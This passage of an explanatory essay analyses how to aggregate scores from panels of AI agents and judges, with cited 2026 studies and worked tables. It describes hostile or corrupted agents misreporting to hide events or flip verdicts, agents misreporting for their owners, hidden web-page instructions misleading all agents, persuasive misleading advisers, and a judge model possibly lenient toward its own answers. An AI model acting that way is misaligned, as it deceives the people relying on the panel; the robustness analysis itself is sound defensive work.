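| Independent noise | Agents miss in different directions | Averaging more agents |
| Shared bias | Most agents miss in the same direction | Correcting the bias, or adding different models |
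| A few compromised agents | One or two agents are far off and the rest are close | A median, or lower weights for those agents |
| Agents acting for parties with a stake | Agents miss in the direction that suits their owners, perhaps only when the stakes are real | A strategyproof rule |

A strategyproof rule, which discourages misreporting, is needed only when the agents act for interested parties. An agent that is trying to answer the question may make errors, but it doesn't choose them to move the result.

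Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an agent to a panel that values a house. The median's guarantee assumes that each party has single-peaked preferences and submits one report. Even when both assumptions hold, the seller's agent will report the highest price on the scale regardless of what the house is worth, like a bank that profits from a high LIBOR.

Shared bias is common among language models. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions. On average, the models gave "yes" a probability significantly above 50 per cent, although only about half of the events happened. Neither the mean nor the median removes this kind of error, but subtracting the average error on past questions does if the bias stays the same.

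When the true values are unknown, the designer can see that agents disagree but not which of them is wrong. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma, the strictest model, gave an average score of 0.158, and Ministral, the most lenient, gave 0.072. Ministral had written the answers, so it may have been lenient towards its own work. But no doctor rated the answers, so Gemma may equally have been too strict.

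### Collecting the reports

A designer can set up a panel in five steps:

1. Put the question to each agent in a separate session, so that no agent sees another's answer.
2. Fix the scale, and tell the agents what its numbers mean.
3. Decide in advance what to do about missing or unreadable answers.
4. Combine the numbers with a formula chosen beforehand.
5. Test the whole panel on questions with known answers, and test it again whenever a model or prompt changes.

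In the medical jury's instructions, scores up to 0.5 meant an acceptable answer with minor concerns, but the program classed an answer as critical if the median for any kind of harm reached 0.4. It therefore classed some answers as critical on scores meant for minor concerns. The jurors also differed in how many values they used. Nemotron gave 28 different values, while OLMo gave 0, 0.2 or 0.5 in 98.5 per cent of cases. If most jurors use only a few values, a small change in the threshold can reclassify many answers at once.

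When the program couldn't read a score, it asked again for a whole number from 0 to 10, and then for "low", "medium" or "high". It converted these words to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so three "high" ratings were enough to make an answer critical. About 2 per cent of all scores came from these retries.

If every retry had failed, the program would have counted the juror's score as 0. This never happened, but 0 is a poor default because it means "harmless". Suppose three jurors give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the other two fail. The median is 0.3 if the program counts the failures as 0 and 0.5 if it leaves them out, so it flags the answer only in the second case. The designer should leave failures out and require a minimum number of valid scores.

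A readable score can still be worthless. In one case, Nemotron gave a score of 0.6 but copied the placeholder from the instructions as its justification.

### Why copies of one model add little

Suppose that all agents' errors have the same variance, and that every pair of errors has the correlation ρ (rho). The mean of n agents is then as precise as the mean of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

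With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

We can think of each agent's error as the sum of a part shared by all the agents and a part specific to that agent. Averaging shrinks only the agent-specific parts, and taking the median doesn't remove the shared part either.

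Copies of one model have the same training, so they share most of their errors. If the designer turns off random sampling, copies with the same prompt give practically identical answers, so ten copies provide about as much information as one. With random sampling the answers differ, but averaging them only recovers the model's typical answer, including its bias.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not scores, since two good agents give similar scores simply by being right. On the medical jury, the correlations between jurors' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, but without the true scores we can't tell how much of that correlation came from shared mistakes. A constant bias doesn't affect the correlation, so the designer also has to check the average error.

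Models from different companies can also share errors. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to estimate the number of discs in photographs of a jar. Averaging one answer from each reduced the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.230 to 0.195, so a typical error fell from a factor of about 3.0 to about 2.8. If the models' errors had been independent, with no shared bias, averaging would have cut the squared error by roughly two thirds rather than 15 per cent. By this measure, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

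Correlation can cause larger errors when a rule adds up evidence. Suppose three agents each give an event a probability of 50 per cent, then find evidence that raises it to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, we can multiply the odds, which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. If all three have read the same article, the right answer is still 70 per cent. Multiplying the odds from ten copies of one agent, each reporting 70 per cent, would give 99.98 per cent.

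Averaging gives 70 per cent in every case, so it is too cautious when the evidence is independent. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, compared averaging with multiplying odds. The typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.161 for averaging and 0.130 for multiplying odds. A designer can use test questions to check which rule suits a particular panel.

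### Tests with hostile agents

Wang also tested panels of ten agents in which some always reported a low probability, in order to hide the events that the panel was supposed to detect. Wang doesn't describe these agents as language models, and most of those in the paper are ordinary statistical classifiers. The table shows the false-negative rate, which is the share of real events that the panel missed:

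| Hostile agents out of ten | Median | Trimmed mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.215 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.314 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.926 | 0.845 | 0.646 |

If three hostile agents give the lowest reports, the two middle reports are the second- and third-lowest honest ones, so the panel misses an event unless nearly all the honest agents are fairly confident. With five hostile agents, the median is halfway between a hostile report and the lowest honest one. If the hostile agents report about 0 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the panel raises an alarm only if every honest agent is almost certain.

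A designer who expects attacks only from below can use an order statistic above the median. If exactly three of ten agents are hostile and submit the lowest reports, the seventh-lowest report is the median of the seven honest ones. However, this rule produces more false alarms when no agent is hostile.

The learned weights come from cases with known outcomes. The program removes each agent in turn and checks whether the panel's error rises or falls:

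new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × (error without the agent − error with the agent))

The constant η (eta) sets how fast the weights change, and the program rescales them so they sum to 1. An agent gains weight if the panel does worse without it. An agent that always reports a low probability soon loses its influence.

Learned weights had the lowest false-negative rate throughout, but part of their advantage over the median was present without any attack. The median's false-negative rate was 0.037 higher than that of learned weights with no hostile agents, and 0.096 higher with three. The false-negative rate also ignores false alarms, so a rule that raises more alarms will look better on this measure.

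Learned weights can help even when most agents are wrong. In another test, on network intrusions, six of ten agents reversed their probabilities. The median missed 97.3 per cent of the attacks, while learned weights missed 1.7 per cent, because the known outcomes showed that the minority was right. But when six agents always reported almost 0, every rule missed every attack. A hostile agent could also report honestly until it has earned a high weight, then start to lie.

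Learning the weights requires enough examples of the event. In a test on credit card fraud, about 1 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so a training set of 50 cases contained an average of 0.5 frauds. Learned weights missed more fraud than equal weights did with 50 or 100 training cases, and less with 200 or more.

### A panel that includes a language model

Wang ran one test with language-model agents, on detecting network intrusions. Four of the eight agents used DeepSeek V4-Pro with different prompts, and the other four were classifiers. Wang used 300 cases to set the weights and 700 for the test.

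| Rule | Correct | Attacks missed | False alarms on normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.3% | 38.6% | 5.2% |
| Median | 75.4% | 38.4% | 5.2% |
| Learned weights | 77.3% | 29.6% | 13.1% |

Without hostile agents, the mean and the median gave almost the same results. Judging by the percentages, learned weights missed about 37 fewer attacks among the 700 cases than the mean did, but raised about 23 more false alarms. That is preferable if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm, but a designer could get part of this effect by keeping the mean and lowering the alarm threshold. The best single agent, one of the classifiers, was correct 78.9 per cent of the time, more often than any of these rules.

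The largest weight, 0.40, went to the DeepSeek agent that reasoned step by step, although it was the second-least accurate of the eight on its own. Two other DeepSeek agents got no weight. The language-model agents raised many false alarms and the classifiers missed many attacks, so the two groups made up for each other's mistakes. A weight therefore measures what an agent adds to this panel, and the designer should recalculate the weights when the panel changes.

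Wang also claims that paying agents according to their contribution makes honesty the best choice whatever the others do. This is wrong for an average, because an agent that aims for an accurate result should report too high if it expects the others to report too low. The payment may also have no effect on an agent working for an outside party. Learned weights are useful against agents with poor records, but they don't make a panel strategyproof.

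### What a median of five can withstand

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa claim that up to two unreliable jurors out of five can't corrupt the verdict, because the median of all five scores equals the median of the three reliable ones. But with two unreliable jurors, the medians are equal only if the two unreliable scores fall on opposite sides of the reliable jurors' median, or equal it.

Suppose the three honest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and both corrupted jurors report 1. The median of all five scores is 0.5, while the median of the honest scores is 0.2. With two of five jurors corrupted, the median is guaranteed only to stay within the range of the honest scores. It does so here, but it crosses the threshold of 0.4 and changes the verdict.

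If two jurors always report 1, the median equals the highest honest score. One kind of harm is enough to make an answer critical, so the two corrupted jurors can trigger that verdict if any of the 21 honest scores, three for each of the seven kinds, is 0.4 or more.

Corrupted jurors can also hide a problem. One answer in the study diagnosed typhoid fever, and the five jurors scored it 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 for false or incomplete information. The median of 0.6 made the answer critical. If any two of the four higher-scoring jurors had reported 0 for everything, the median would have fallen to 0.3 and the answer would have passed. Passing might have been correct in this case, because the symptoms were typical of typhoid fever. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say the verdict may have been a false positive.

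A designer can estimate this risk from past scores by replacing each pair of jurors' scores with 0s, then with 1s, and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, the panel needs more jurors, or a person should review answers close to the threshold.

### When one party controls many agents

Creating another agent costs almost nothing, so a party can increase its influence by sending several. Suppose the five residents in the park example send agents to report their true peaks, and the resident with a peak of 90 sends more than one.

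| Agents sent by the resident at 90 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 30 |
| 3 | 55.7 | 60 |
| 5 | 63.3 | 90 |

With five of the nine agents, this resident alone determines the median. The median is group strategyproof, so the resident still has no reason to lie about their peak and gains only from having the extra agents.

The solution is to count parties instead of agents. If the town first combines each resident's agents into one report and then takes the median of the five reports, the result is 30 however many agents anyone sends. To do this, the town has to know who controls each agent, and different names or prompts don't prove that agents belong to different parties. The town could require each agent to be registered to a verified person or company.

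An outsider may also influence agents that belong to different parties. For example, if every agent reads the same web page, instructions hidden in it could mislead all of them at once. The median protects only against a corrupted minority, so it fails in this case. Giving the agents different sources or using different models makes it less likely that one trick will work on most of them.

### Letting agents discuss the answer

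A formula uses only the agents' numbers, not their reasons. If one agent has noticed something the others missed, a discussion can spread that information.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues first asked their three models for separate answers. The models then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number. In all four tasks, the agreed number was on average more accurate than the mean of the group's separate answers.

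| Task | Cases analysed | Most accurate model alone, compared with the discussion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating discs in a jar | 14 photographs | Gemini was better |
| Judging research papers | 100 submissions | Claude was better |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI agent | 25 records containing sabotage | No clear difference |
| Forecasting the 2026 World Cup | 44 events | Gemini was better |

In the jar task, discussion reduced the average squared error from 0.195 to 0.164. Showing the models one another's estimates without discussion also reduced it, but by less. When three copies of the same model discussed the task, their agreed answers were no more accurate than the mean of their separate ones, presumably because each copy had little information that the others lacked.

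Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues recommend discussion among different models partly because nobody can know in advance which model will be best at a new task. A designer with enough test questions can find out, and may then do better using the best model alone. They also compared discussion only with the mean, so their results don't show whether it would beat a median or learned weights.

Agents usually repeat the agreed number after the discussion. In the sabotage task, 417 of the 447 private ratings given after the discussion were identical to it. Taking the median of these ratings therefore adds almost no information, so the designer should record each agent's answer before the discussion starts.

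### Letting one model read the others

All the agents in those discussions were trying to find the right answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which some agents were instructed to mislead. One model made the final decision after reading answers and arguments from five advisers, which were also models. The questions were multiple-choice and included tests of academic knowledge and social reasoning. Up to five of the advisers argued for a wrong answer.

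Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time. A simple vote among the advisers would also fail when three of the five choose the same wrong answer, so the collapse alone doesn't show that a formula is safer than a deciding model.

A better argument for a formula is that presentation can sway a model that reads the reports. When Ko and colleagues had a single misleading adviser write three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B fell by about 10 percentage points on social-reasoning questions whose text contained enough information to answer them. More capable advisers were also more persuasive when they argued for a wrong answer. In a median or a vote, a report counts the same however long or eloquent its supporting argument is.

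Ko and colleagues mainly tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer ones may resist pressure better. However, a model trained to reason before answering was also susceptible.

Discussion therefore suits a panel of agents that the designer controls and trusts, while a formula is safer if some may be hostile. The designer can also combine the two by dividing the agents into separate discussion groups and taking the median of the groups' numbers. With 15 agents in five groups, two hostile agents can mislead at most two groups, so the result stays within the range of the other three groups' numbers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also used several groups for each question but averaged the groups' numbers, so one misled group could still have shifted the result.

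### Forecasting panels

Forecasts are a good test of a panel because the models can't have seen the answers in their training data. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues collected 12 separate forecasts and four group forecasts for each of 44 World Cup events. They compared these forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The average of the group forecasts was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts for 31 events.

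The discussion groups and the market did not differ significantly in accuracy. The market was more accurate than the average of the separate forecasts in 30 of the 44 events, but that difference wasn't clearly significant either (p = 0.067). Bettors knew about recent results and injuries, while the models had only the names of the teams and training data that ended between May 2024 and July 2025.

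This is encouraging, but 44 football events are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the market. The favourites won 35 of them, so a forecaster who always backed the favourites would also have done fairly well. Schoenegger and co-authors similarly found in 2024 that a panel of twelve models did about as well as a crowd of 925 human forecasters. That comparison used only 31 questions, which are also too few to rule out a real difference.
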